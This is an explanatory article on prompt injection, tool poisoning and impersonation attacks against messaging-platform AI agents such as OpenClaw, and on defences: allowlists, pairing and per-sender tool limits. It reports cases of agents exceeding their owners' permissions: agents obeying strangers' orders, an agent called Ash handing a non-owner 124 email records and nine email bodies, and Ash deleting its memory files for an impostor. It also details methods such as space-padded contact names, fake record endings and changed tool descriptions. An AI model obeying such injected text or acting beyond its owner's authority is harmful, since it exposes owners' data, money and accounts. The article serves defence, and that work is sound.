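# Prompt injection and impersonation attacks on AI agents in messaging and social platforms

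## How an agent reads messages, and what an attacker can gain

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a person, using tools to do things such as send messages or read files. That person is the agent's owner and sets its permissions. People now connect agents to their WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram, email and social media accounts, where the agents read incoming messages, answer some of them and do small jobs. Almost anyone can write to such an account. An outsider is anyone who can get text to the agent but has no authority over it, such as a customer, a spammer, another member of a group chat or the author of a web page the agent opens.

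In a prompt injection attack, the model follows an outsider's text as an instruction. Two parties besides the owner can act against it. The agent maker is the company or project that builds the agent software, and it often isn't the maker of the model inside. The platform operator runs the messaging or social service where the agent reads and posts.

### From a Twitter bot to personal agents

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside, a data researcher, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to print something else instead. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text, even after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an old way of entering commands into a database through a form field.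 Researchers at Preamble, an AI safety startup, had already published a paper on the weakness, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

The first public victim, within the week, was a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a remote job site. The bot used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Twitter users made it repeat nonsense, reveal its initial instructions and, in one case, threaten the president. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot went offline. Willison told Ars Technica at the time that the harm would mostly be embarrassment, which was a fair judgement of a bot that only posted replies.

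An attacker can control a model built into an application without talking to it, by hiding instructions in outside content that the model reads. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a test of agents against prompt injection, cites *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) among the early work showing this. In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) listed reported data-theft attacks of this kind against ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and more than a dozen other products. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left.

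Personal agents that people install and configure themselves came next. The best known is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 as Warelay. It was renamed Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It can run on different language models, and its owner gives it work mainly by texting it through messaging apps. It spread quickly in early 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, describes it as the software behind many of the accounts on Moltbook, a site where agents post and people watch. Its code and documentation are public, and much of the research on messaging agents tests it.

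### One message, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an agent that manages her WhatsApp and email, and a customer asks on WhatsApp whether an order has shipped. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the stages between that message and the answer, and other agents work in much the same way.

1. WhatsApp delivers the message to the agent software, which decides whether to process it. On most chat channels OpenClaw's default is to answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent processes anything from that sender. A shop that wants its agent to serve new customers cannot keep that default.
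2. The software assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read on this turn: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, earlier conversation and the new message. Each piece carries a message role, a label (system, user, tool result) that tells the model where the text came from.
3. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to perform an action. Here it might ask to search the mailbox for the order number.
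4. The software executes the call, refuses it or sends it to the owner for approval. The result goes back into the context as a tool result and the model runs again, until it has an answer.
5. The software sends the answer and saves the exchange.

OpenClaw checks the arguments of a tool call against the tool's schema before running it. This only checks the call's form, so a correctly written request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger passes, just as a search for an order number does, unless the agent maker or owner has set a rule against it.

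Zhao and colleagues write the same loop in symbols, which helps show where it goes wrong. The context at step t is C = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent, C_env), which contains trusted rules, the owner's request, the agent's own history, and everything that came in from outside. A function Γ turns the context into the model's input, x = Γ(C), and the model Π maps that input to an action, u = Π(x). If u is a tool call, a gate P checks both the context and the call and returns one of three decisions, P(C, u) = allow, review or block. The model receives only x, in which the four separate parts of C have become one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The gate is ordinary software and can still use the separate parts, but in an undefended agent it allows whatever the installation does not already forbid.

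### Why outside text can work as an order

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's data to the database separately, and the database never executes the data. In 2022 Willison wished for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for the material to work on. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

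In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them manages to exploit. Classical cases can be fixed, but he thinks this one may never be fixed completely and that builders should work on reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they do.

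Message roles are meant to supply the missing distinction. Model makers train their models to rank system text above user text and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions, but the models' architecture does not enforce this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well a model's internal activations reflect the role labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then applied it to real conversations and relabelled user-written text as tool output, the classifier still assigned the text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, so the way the text was written outweighed its label.

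Ye and colleagues hid the same request to leak a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, varying only the surrounding words. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the request looked least like user text by the classifier's measure, and 70% of the time when it looked most like user text.

The classifier results come from four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. In a separate test by the same team, plain injections in a web page succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, so training does make models more resistant. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why new wording gets through.

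An attacker can fake a role in two ways. The first is to include the character strings that mark roles. Some servers for self-hosted models convert these strings into structural markers wherever they occur, so the model could read part of an email containing them as a new system turn. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the software strips such strings from outside content, and that hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning. The second way is to write text that merely sounds like the owner or the system. Stripping can't stop this, because the text contains no special strings.

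Two theoretical papers argue that training cannot close this second gap with certainty. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a model that infers authority from content is applying a rule of thumb to text the attacker controls, and the attacker can always look for wording that the model will accept as authoritative. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for markers and for position in the text, since position indicates where a token is, not who wrote it. This limit applies to models that represent instructions and data alike, so the paper allows an exception for ASIDE, an experimental design by Zverev and colleagues that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the first layer on. Both papers' arguments are about guarantees,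 and a model without one could still resist nearly every attack in practice.

### Four attacks on one shop

Suppose a stranger wants the shop's customer list. The simplest attempt is a WhatsApp message that asks about opening hours and then tells the agent to send the names and addresses from recent orders. This is direct prompt injection, in which an outsider gives the agent instructions in the conversation it is answering.

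The stranger could also put the same request in an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. The next morning, the owner asks the agent to go through her new mail. The agent opens the email and the model follows the request. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are in content the agent reads while doing a task, such as an email, a post or a web page. The owner's harmless request triggers the attack. Restricting who may message the agent does not prevent it, as OpenClaw warns, because the agent reads the email as part of its work for the owner.

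In a third message, the stranger claims to be the owner, writing from a new phone. The stranger has copied her picture and changed the display name to hers. The display name is the name shown beside a message, and the account holder can usually choose it. This is impersonation, which means posing as the owner or another trusted party so that the agent grants the attacker that party's authority.

In the fourth version, the stranger imitates an automatic record instead of posing as a person. The stranger claims in it that a manager has already approved the export of the customer list and that the agent only needs to finish it. A forged notice is text from an outsider made to look like a message from the system, the platform, an integration (a connected service, such as a payment provider) or an approver. The attack techniques that Zhao and colleagues tested include invented approval trails,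 false integration notices and fake policy updates.

These categories overlap because direct and indirect injection are defined by the route the text takes, while impersonation and forged notices are defined by the authority it claims. An invoice email signed with the owner's name, for example, is both indirect injection and impersonation. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still obey an impostor if the software had accepted him as the owner, so defence against impersonation requires an identity check outside the model.

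Authors also use these terms differently. Zhao and colleagues count a stranger's message in a group chat as indirect injection, although the version of OpenClaw they tested gave it the same user role as the owner's messages. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to break its maker's rules. He considers jailbreaking an embarrassment for the maker, whereas prompt injection harms the agent's owner.

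### What the attacker is after

Attackers usually want data, money, messages sent in the owner's name, or lasting control of the agent or the computer it runs on. Zhao and colleagues tested most of these goals on a real server with test accounts. Their attacks tried to make OpenClaw email out files connected with a cryptocurrency wallet, send a summary of the inbox to a stranger, transfer a small sum from the wallet, switch off the firewall and automatic updates, and download and run a script. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the goal was reached. Over 169 cases, the share of attempts that succeeded (the attack success rate) ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures come from one installation and a chosen mix of attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often a given shop would suffer an attack.

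The danger of messages sent in the owner's name is easy to underestimate. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with message tools can by default send across conversations and services, so an attacker's instruction on WhatsApp can make a shop's agent email every supplier. The emails come from the shop's real address, so a supplier who checks the sender will find nothing wrong. An attacker can also gain lasting control from a single success by weakening a security setting or adding a false entry to the agent's persistent memory, the notes it keeps between conversations and rereads.

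Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steer an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three, because he does not trust filters that are claimed to catch 95% of attacks. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address provides the third capability, because the address can contain the stolen data.

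The shop's agent has all three even without unusual tools: it can read private orders and messages, strangers write to it all day, and its job is to answer them. WhatsApp alone gives an attacker a way to send the agent instructions and a way to get data out, and the owner cannot remove either without giving up the service she wanted.

The trifecta covers only data theft. To send a false message, move money or switch off a firewall, an attacker needs only text that reaches the model and a tool that can do the damage. For those cases, David C suggests a more general measure, which is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop owner, that means a stranger could use her WhatsApp, her mailbox and whatever else she has connected.

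## Finding every route by which outside text reaches the agent

The shop owner knows that her agent reads WhatsApp messages from customers and emails from suppliers, but it also reads messages from group chat members she never invited, contact card names that strangers filled in, and the developer's description of every tool she connects. She needs to list these routes before she chooses defences, because a filter or permission rule only covers the routes somebody knew about.

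The best place to start is the complete request that the agent software sends to the model. The security company Imperva captured this traffic for its June 2026 study, *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, to see how OpenClaw passed on a shared location. Anyone securing an agent can do the same by sending a harmless test phrase through each route, finding it in the request, and noting who could have written it, whether the owner would have seen it, and which message role it carries.

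| Route | Who can write to it | Does the owner see what the agent sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Anyone with the number or handle, unless the software requires pairing or an allowlist | Yes, if she opens the chat, though the agent may answer first |
| Group chats | Every member, including people she did not add | Yes, if she reads every message |
| Email | Anyone with the address | Not always, because an email can contain text that mail apps don't display |
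| Phone notifications | Anyone whose message or app triggers one | Often only the first line |
| Contact cards, locations and other message objects | Whoever created the object, even if someone else forwards it | Often not, because apps shorten long fields |
| Social posts | Anyone with an account on the platform | Only the posts she opens, while the agent may read the whole feed |
| Web pages | The page's author, and anyone who can comment there | Not always, because pages can hide text |
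| Shared files and code | Anyone who can edit the folder, or the publisher of a code package | Rarely in full |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, who may change them later | At most when she first approves the tool |

Phone notifications are easy to overlook as a route to the agent because the owner may never have thought of them as an input. Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, reports that researchers at SafeBreach Labs got Google's Gemini assistant to follow instructions hidden in one.

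The person who delivers a text often didn't write it. If an owner forwards a stranger's contact card to her agent, the stranger's text arrives from her account and passes any check on the sender. One message can also arrive by two routes. OpenClaw's pairing check holds back a direct message from an unknown number, but if the agent uses a tool to look through the owner's chat list, it gets the same message in the tool's result, where no pairing check applies.

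### A live test of seven routes

LivePI, published in May 2026, shows how much the route matters. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 on a rented server with a live Gmail account, test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They put a fictional owner's files on the server, including a bank statement and a wallet key, and restored them before every run.

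Each case combines a surface (the place where the attacker's content enters), an attack technique and one of the five goals listed earlier. Seven surfaces, twelve techniques and five goals would give 420 combinations. Many of these aren't feasible, and Zhao and colleagues built 169:

- In the three group chats, an attacker posted a message that mentioned the agent and stated the goal. One technique and five goals on three apps gave 15 cases.
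- In an email, a to-do list on the server and a public tutorial on Gist (GitHub's service for sharing short texts), they used ten written templates, several of them built around a false claim of authority. This gave 150 cases.
- In a public code repository, they put the attack in a software package whose code ran when the agent imported it. This gave 4 cases, because the fifth goal was itself to download and run a script.

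The email, document and tutorial attacks each started with an ordinary request from the owner: check the five latest emails and reply, complete a to-do list in order, or follow a tutorial's setup steps. The group-chat attacks required no action from the owner. The table gives the attack success rate for each surface.

| Surface (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
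|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on how many cases each surface contributed. For GPT-5.3-Codex the successes were 15 in group chats, 10 in email, 17 in the local document, 4 in the repository and none in the tutorial:

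(15 + 10 + 17 + 4 + 0) / 169 = 46 / 169 = 27.2%

Email, the document and the tutorial make up 89% of the cases because each could take ten templates, so their share doesn't reflect how often a real agent meets such attacks. If each of the seven surfaces counted equally, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex would be 64.9% on the same runs. Leaving out the group chats would lower it to 20.1%. The change is larger for Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate falls from 10.7% to 1.9% without group chats because 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through them. The totals compare models fairly on identical cases, but an owner learns more from the rows for the routes her own agent uses.

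Some differences between the rows are hard to explain. GLM-5 carried out half the attacks in the local document and none in the tutorial, although in both cases the owner asked it to carry out the steps in the text. OpenClaw puts pages fetched from the web between markers that label them as untrusted, which might have helped. However, the tutorial attacks were also in footnotes, code comments and similar places where a model might overlook them, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

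Unlike the other attacks, the repository attacks hid malicious code in functions that appeared to do routine jobs, such as checking for a new version. The code ran as soon as the agent imported the package. The model didn't have to obey any hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions could miss the attack entirely. An inventory should include the code an agent may install as well as the text it reads. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, four cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even four successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 40%.

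The other figures are also rough. Zhao and colleagues chose the ten templates from a catalogue of 77 during pilot runs, and they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. The judge was GPT-5.3, which is related to one of the tested models, but the researchers also checked sent emails, wallet transactions and changed settings directly.

### Why every group-chat attack worked

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause of the group-chat result in OpenClaw's code. The software added each accepted group message to the conversation with the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's messages. It gave tool output, including emails and files, the role "toolResult". A request to transfer cryptocurrency therefore reached the model with the same label whether the owner or a stranger in the group had written it. The attacks worked even from an account that had never paired with the agent and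 couldn't message it outside the group. OpenClaw separately restricted some tools to the owner, but this didn't prevent the attacks.

The shared role is a likely cause, and Zhao and colleagues call it one of the main ones, but they did not isolate its effect. The group messages were also worded differently from the other attacks and addressed the agent directly, and nobody reran them with a different role. The role can't be the only factor, because attacks through email, the document and the tutorial all shared the "toolResult" role, yet their success rates ranged from 0 to 50%.

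It is also debatable whether these attacks count as prompt injection. The message did not disguise its instruction to the agent as information, and the software was set to accept instructions from anyone in the group. This resembles a missing permission check, as if a company's website let any visitor delete customer accounts. Five models that behaved very differently on the document cases all produced the same result here, which fits this view.

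Zhao and colleagues treat everything from outside as untrusted, whatever role the software assigns to it, so they count the attacks as injection. This is also reasonable, because the sender had no authority over the agent, the model carried out the order, and the owner's loss would be the same whatever the attacks were called.

The name matters mainly because different names suggest different repairs. Calling the problem injection suggests making the model more resistant, but a model has little basis for telling a stranger's order from the owner's when the two look alike. OpenClaw's January 2026 documentation describes a line at the end of each batch of group messages that gives the sender's name and number. This helps the model identify the sender but doesn't tell it whom to obey. The software knows which account sent each message and can reject it before the model runs. The 100% figure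 is therefore best read as a result about permissions, and it is weak evidence of how well any of the five models resists disguised instructions.

### When OpenClaw closed group chats by default

Zhao and colleagues say that the version they tested defaulted to the open group policy, which lets any member address the agent. This conflicts with OpenClaw's own records.

The project restricted direct messages first. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes from early January, urged owners to update as soon as possible because the new version locked down direct messages by default. Groups were still open at some point before mid-January. Anyone in a group could trigger the agent by mentioning it, and the Telegram instructions recommended this setting for most users. The project then changed the default to an allowlist, so the agent ignores group messages until the owner lists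 the permitted senders or groups. The code change, OpenClaw's *fix: default groupPolicy to allowlist*, applied to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, and included automated tests of the new default on all six.

This happened by 12 January 2026, when OpenClaw's documentation page on group chats, *Groups* (2026), already described groups as restricted. Zhao and colleagues tested a version from about ten weeks later. In early April, shortly after that version's release, *Groups* still gave the allowlist as the default and added that an empty list blocks all group messages.

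Two later bugs affected allowlists, but neither explains the discrepancy. OpenClaw's (2026) February release notes for version 2026.2.22 listed a fix that kept groups closed when an owner chose the allowlist policy but named no groups. OSV's *CVE-2026-33578* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.3.28 that silently turned some allowlists into open policies. The version used in LivePI had this flaw, but it affected Google Chat and Zalo, which Zhao and colleagues didn't use.

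The test installation may have kept an open setting from an older configuration, or someone may have chosen it during setup. Neither explanation is confirmed, but either way, LivePI's group-chat result applies to agents whose owners let them accept messages from everyone in the group. Some owners do this on purpose, as a shop might in a group for its customers, and others may have followed the old Telegram advice and never changed the setting back.

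An allowlist also leaves a gap because it controls who can trigger the agent, but quoted messages and recent group history from anyone can still reach the model. Suppose a customer who isn't on the list posts an instruction in the shop's group, and the owner replies to that post and mentions the agent. The owner is allowed to trigger the agent, and the model receives the customer's text as the quoted message. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Groups*, the software selects the available tools by who triggered the turn, so the model reads the customer's instruction with access to the owner's tools. Owners can set the software to drop such context from unlisted senders, but it is included by default.

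### Instructions inside contact cards and locations

Imperva's researchers looked for content that neither the model nor the owner would recognise as an attack. They first gave OpenClaw, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an image with text hidden in a colour close to the background. The text was an instruction to download and run a script from an unknown server. The model ignored it, and the researchers thought this was probably because models have been trained on many such attacks. They then tried objects that a model would rarely have seen used in such attacks.

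An attack using a shared contact worked. The attacker sends the owner a contact and gives her a reason to pass it to her agent, such as looking up the person's business. The contact's name begins normally, continues with a long run of spaces and ends with the instruction. WhatsApp shows only the first few characters, so the owner sees an ordinary name.

OpenClaw put the whole contact name into the text of the owner's message, between angle brackets and followed by the phone number. Contact names can contain angle brackets, so an attacker could put a closing bracket in the name, and the words after it would look like part of what the owner had written. The agent downloaded and ran the researchers' script, which created an empty file as proof.

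The same approach worked with the full-name field of a vCard, a common file format for contacts, and with the label on a shared map location, which can contain free text, unlike the coordinates. In all three cases the owner forwarded the object herself, so an allowlist of senders would have let it through.

Imperva says the attack worked because the instruction was unfamiliar to the model and appeared inside the owner's message. The comparison with the image can't show which factor mattered more, because both changed together. The report also demonstrates the attack on only one model and gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

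OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the owner's message and into a separate block of data marked as untrusted. This makes the text's origin clearer, but the text still reaches the model and can still do harm. Imperva saw similar handling in other assistants, which it did not name, and pointed out that no standard governs how software should turn message objects into text for a model, so each agent maker decides for itself.

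### Two ways to steal a WhatsApp history

Tool descriptions are the least visible route in the table. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which programs called MCP servers offer tools to the agent. The server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. Whoever controls a server can therefore put text in front of the model without sending the owner a message. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the name "tool poisoning" for attacks made through these descriptions.

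The company demonstrated one against WhatsApp in April 2025. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the owner has connected her agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to a second server that offers a random fact of the day. The attack has four steps:

1. The second server first presents a harmless description, and the owner approves the tool.
2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description. The agent programs in the test did not tell the owner about the change.
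3. The new description tells the model that outgoing WhatsApp messages must go through a certain phone number and must include the list of recent chats.
4. The owner later asks the agent to send someone a message. The model sends it to the attacker's number with the chat history attached.

The attack worked without the agent ever using the fact-of-the-day tool, because the agent only had to read the tool's description. For the same reason, running the malicious server in an isolated environment wouldn't have helped. The stolen data left through WhatsApp, which the owner trusted and had connected herself.

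The agent programs in the demonstration, Cursor and Claude Desktop, asked the owner to confirm each tool call. In Cursor's confirmation window, the message looked like a short greeting. The stolen data came after a long run of spaces, so she could see it only by scrolling right, and the recipient appeared as a bare phone number that she would have had to recognise as wrong.

Two days later Invariant Labs added a second attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the owner's WhatsApp number and send her a message. When she next gave the agent a task that involved listing her chats, the message came back in the tool's result. The instructions from the first attack did not work there unchanged, so the researchers had to begin the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record. This made the text after them seem to lie outside the message, and the agent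 leaked her WhatsApp contacts.

The closing bracket in Imperva's contact name works the same way as the imitation record ending here. In both cases, the software had turned structured data into plain text, and the attacker wrote the character that seemed to end the field.

The second attack was somewhat harder than the first. Invariant Labs suggests that models may be trained to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. If so, attackers have more influence over the model when they write in a tool description, but fewer of them can do it, because the owner has to install their tool, whereas a stranger needs only a phone number to send a message. An attacker can also use a description to delay the attack. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a description can contain instructions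 to forward the whole conversation when the owner types a common phrase such as "thank you", or when something resembling a password or a financial identifier appears.

### Who can close which route

The agent maker has the most control, because its software controls what enters the context and under which role. The maker can document every field that reaches the model, so that owners don't have to capture network traffic to find them. It can keep names, labels and quoted messages separate from the owner's text, and encode them so that a bracket or quotation mark inside a field doesn't look like the end of that field. This encoding reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a model doesn't parse text as strictly as a program does. The maker can also store the tool descriptions an owner has approved and ask her again when one changes, which would have exposed the first WhatsApp attack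 before it began.

A messaging service could limit the length of contact names and location labels, remove long runs of spaces, and show the complete field before someone forwards it. It could also tell agent software who created a forwarded object, as well as who forwarded it. Platform operators have little influence over email from other providers or over web pages, and none over the tools an agent's owner installs.

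The owner can remove some routes. The shop needs its WhatsApp messages and its mailbox, but the agent probably has no reason to read a traders' group chat or keep a tool that supplies random facts. On OpenClaw, she should check whether her groups are open, since a setting made before January 2026 may still apply. OpenClaw's diagnostic command warns about open groups, and its security audit lists risky settings. On some workspace chat services, such as ClickClack, OpenClaw skips its usual pairing rule and trusts everyone in the workspace by default. She should repeat the inventory whenever she adds a tool or updates the software, because either can open a new route.

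## Deciding who may give the agent orders

Once the shop owner knows whose text can reach her agent, she has to decide whose instructions it should follow. It should follow her own. A customer's message might justify looking up that customer's purchase but nothing else, and a message from an unknown member of a group chat shouldn't make the agent do anything.

The agent software can settle this before the model reads a word, in four steps:

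1. Authenticate the account. The software confirms that the message really came from the platform and from the account it names.
2. Find the stable account ID, the fixed identifier that a platform assigns to an account and that survives a change of display name.
3. Look up what this account may do in this channel: start a turn, give commands, use particular tools.
4. Pass the text to the model, along with only those tools that the account may use.

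Each step relies on the one before it, since a list of permitted IDs is useless if anyone can forge an ID. The model comes last because an outsider's messages can influence it, while code that compares two ID numbers gives the same result however urgent or polite the message is.

Owners rarely think about authentication, because the platform does most of it. Telegram, for example, checks its users' logins and attaches the sender's ID to each message. The weak point is the delivery to the agent. Telegram can deliver messages by webhook, sending each one as a web request to an address where the agent software listens. A secret in the request shows that it came from Telegram. According to a list of OpenClaw flaws maintained by the software development company GitLab, some versions accepted these requests unchecked if the owner hadn't set a secret. Anyone who could reach the address could then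 forge a message with the owner's ID, and the message could pass the allowlist. OpenClaw doesn't use webhooks for Telegram by default, so the flaw affected only owners who had turned them on.

Email senders are harder for the agent to identify. The sender writes the "From" line, and no account ID works across all providers. A receiving mail service can check whether a message came from the domain in the address, but this doesn't identify the person who wrote it. The shop's agent should therefore do less in response to an email than in response to a message from the owner's own chat account.

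### Pairing, allowlists and mentions

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages, and the owner can choose one for each channel:

- **Pairing**, the default, holds back an unknown sender's messages until the owner approves a code.
- **Allowlist** ignores everyone who isn't on the list and sends no code.
- **Open** lets anyone write to the agent. The owner also has to put an asterisk in the allowlist, which makes it harder to open a channel by accident.
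- **Disabled** ignores all direct messages.

A pairing code expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. A shop could reach that limit on a busy morning, and a fourth new customer would presumably have to wait.

Pairing records that the owner approved an account, but it doesn't prove who uses it. A stranger can copy a supplier's name and picture, write to the agent and hope that the owner approves the request out of habit. The owner can prevent this by calling the supplier on a number she already has and asking for the pairing code. If the supplier's answer matches the code in the request, the request came from the supplier's account.

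In group chats, the owner has to decide which groups the agent listens to and which members can trigger it there. OpenClaw checks the group and sender lists first and then looks for a mention of the agent, if the owner requires one. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but an unlisted sender still can't trigger the agent by replying. The mention requirement keeps the agent from responding while people talk to each other. It offers little security by itself, because anyone can type the agent's name, as the attackers in LivePI did.

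OpenClaw advises owners to decide who may trigger the agent based on who is in the group. In a private group of family or colleagues, it is normal to let every member do so. Where strangers can join or post, as in a shop's customer group, OpenClaw recommends keeping either a list of allowed senders or a requirement that messages mention the agent. The LivePI results suggest that a mention requirement alone would be a poor choice there.

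By default, OpenClaw uses a channel's allowlist and pairing approvals to decide who may use slash commands, which are short control instructions that begin with a slash. The owner can instead write a separate list of people who may use them. Without that list, an asterisk in the allowlist effectively opens commands to everyone on the channel. A shop owner who opens WhatsApp to new customers therefore needs a separate command list to prevent them from using commands.

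OpenClaw also puts all direct messages into one continuing conversation by default, so that an owner can start a task on Telegram and finish it on WhatsApp. When several people write to the agent, a customer's morning message becomes part of the conversation the owner continues in the afternoon, and another customer might get an answer that draws on it. Owners can instead give each sender a separate conversation, which OpenClaw's security audit recommends when it detects several senders. This setting separates only the conversations, so OpenClaw recommends separate installations for people who might attack each other through a shared one.

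### Different tools for different senders

Permission to talk to the agent shouldn't bring permission to use everything it can do. As the previous section described, OpenClaw selects the available tools by who triggered the turn. For the shop, the rights might look like this:

| Sender | Where the sender can trigger the agent | What the agent may do for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Direct messages and her staff group | Everything she has enabled, with her approval for risky actions |
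| Employee | Staff group | Search orders and reply in the group |
| Customer | Direct messages | Look up that customer's own orders and reply in the same chat |
| Member of the traders' group | Nowhere | Nothing |

In the customer's row, the software should take the phone number for the order search from the verified sender ID. If the model filled in the number, a customer could try to get it to use someone else's.

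It is safer to start each kind of sender with no tools and add the ones the job requires than to reserve a few obviously dangerous tools for the owner. The LivePI group-chat attacks showed that reserving a few tools isn't enough.

### What happened when the model had to judge

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, and had Discord connections, email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted shell (command-line) access. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

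Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people write to an agent directly. They also didn't try to measure failure rates but, like penetration testers, looked for single working attacks, because one is enough to prove a weakness exists. Their cases are therefore little help in estimating how often a carefully configured agent would fail. The cases are more useful as examples of what a model may do when it has to work out for itself who is in charge.

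In the second published case, outsiders simply asked the agents to do things. One researcher, who didn't own either of the Claude agents, asked them to list, create and transfer files, and to show the contents of some. The agents complied with most of the requests, even those with no clear purpose or benefit to their owner. One agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed his private email address in the process.

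The most serious disclosure in this case came from Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. A researcher had sent Ash an email that arrived empty because of a technical fault. He then contacted Ash on Discord, rejected the solutions it offered and accused it of a privacy breach, for which it apologised. He said time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying he could find what he needed faster by filtering a list. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and internal message numbers, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him the bodies of nine unrelated emails.

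Ash had access to the mailbox and no rule about who could use that access, so the outcome depended on how reasonable the request sounded. The researcher didn't need to pose as the owner or hide an instruction. The agents in this case mostly refused requests that looked suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. Wording also mattered in another case, where an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. If the software had made the mailbox tool available only when the owner was asking, the researcher's story about a lost email wouldn't have mattered.

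### A copied name in a new channel

Case 8 of the same study was an impersonation attack. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The attempt failed because Ash compared the Discord user IDs and found that the account hadn't changed.

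The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the copied name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from this channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of its interactions with people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrator access.

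The attacker's account ID was the same in both channels, but only the first conversation happened to contain what the model needed to detect the deception. Giving each sender a separate conversation protects privacy, but it also means that a warning in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. The owner's ID therefore has to be somewhere that applies to every conversation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's system instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs, and an attacker could try to explain a mismatch away, for example by claiming to have lost an account. A check in the software is stronger. If the software had allowed a shutdown or the deletion of those files only when the request came from Chris's ID, the model's identification of the sender would not have mattered.

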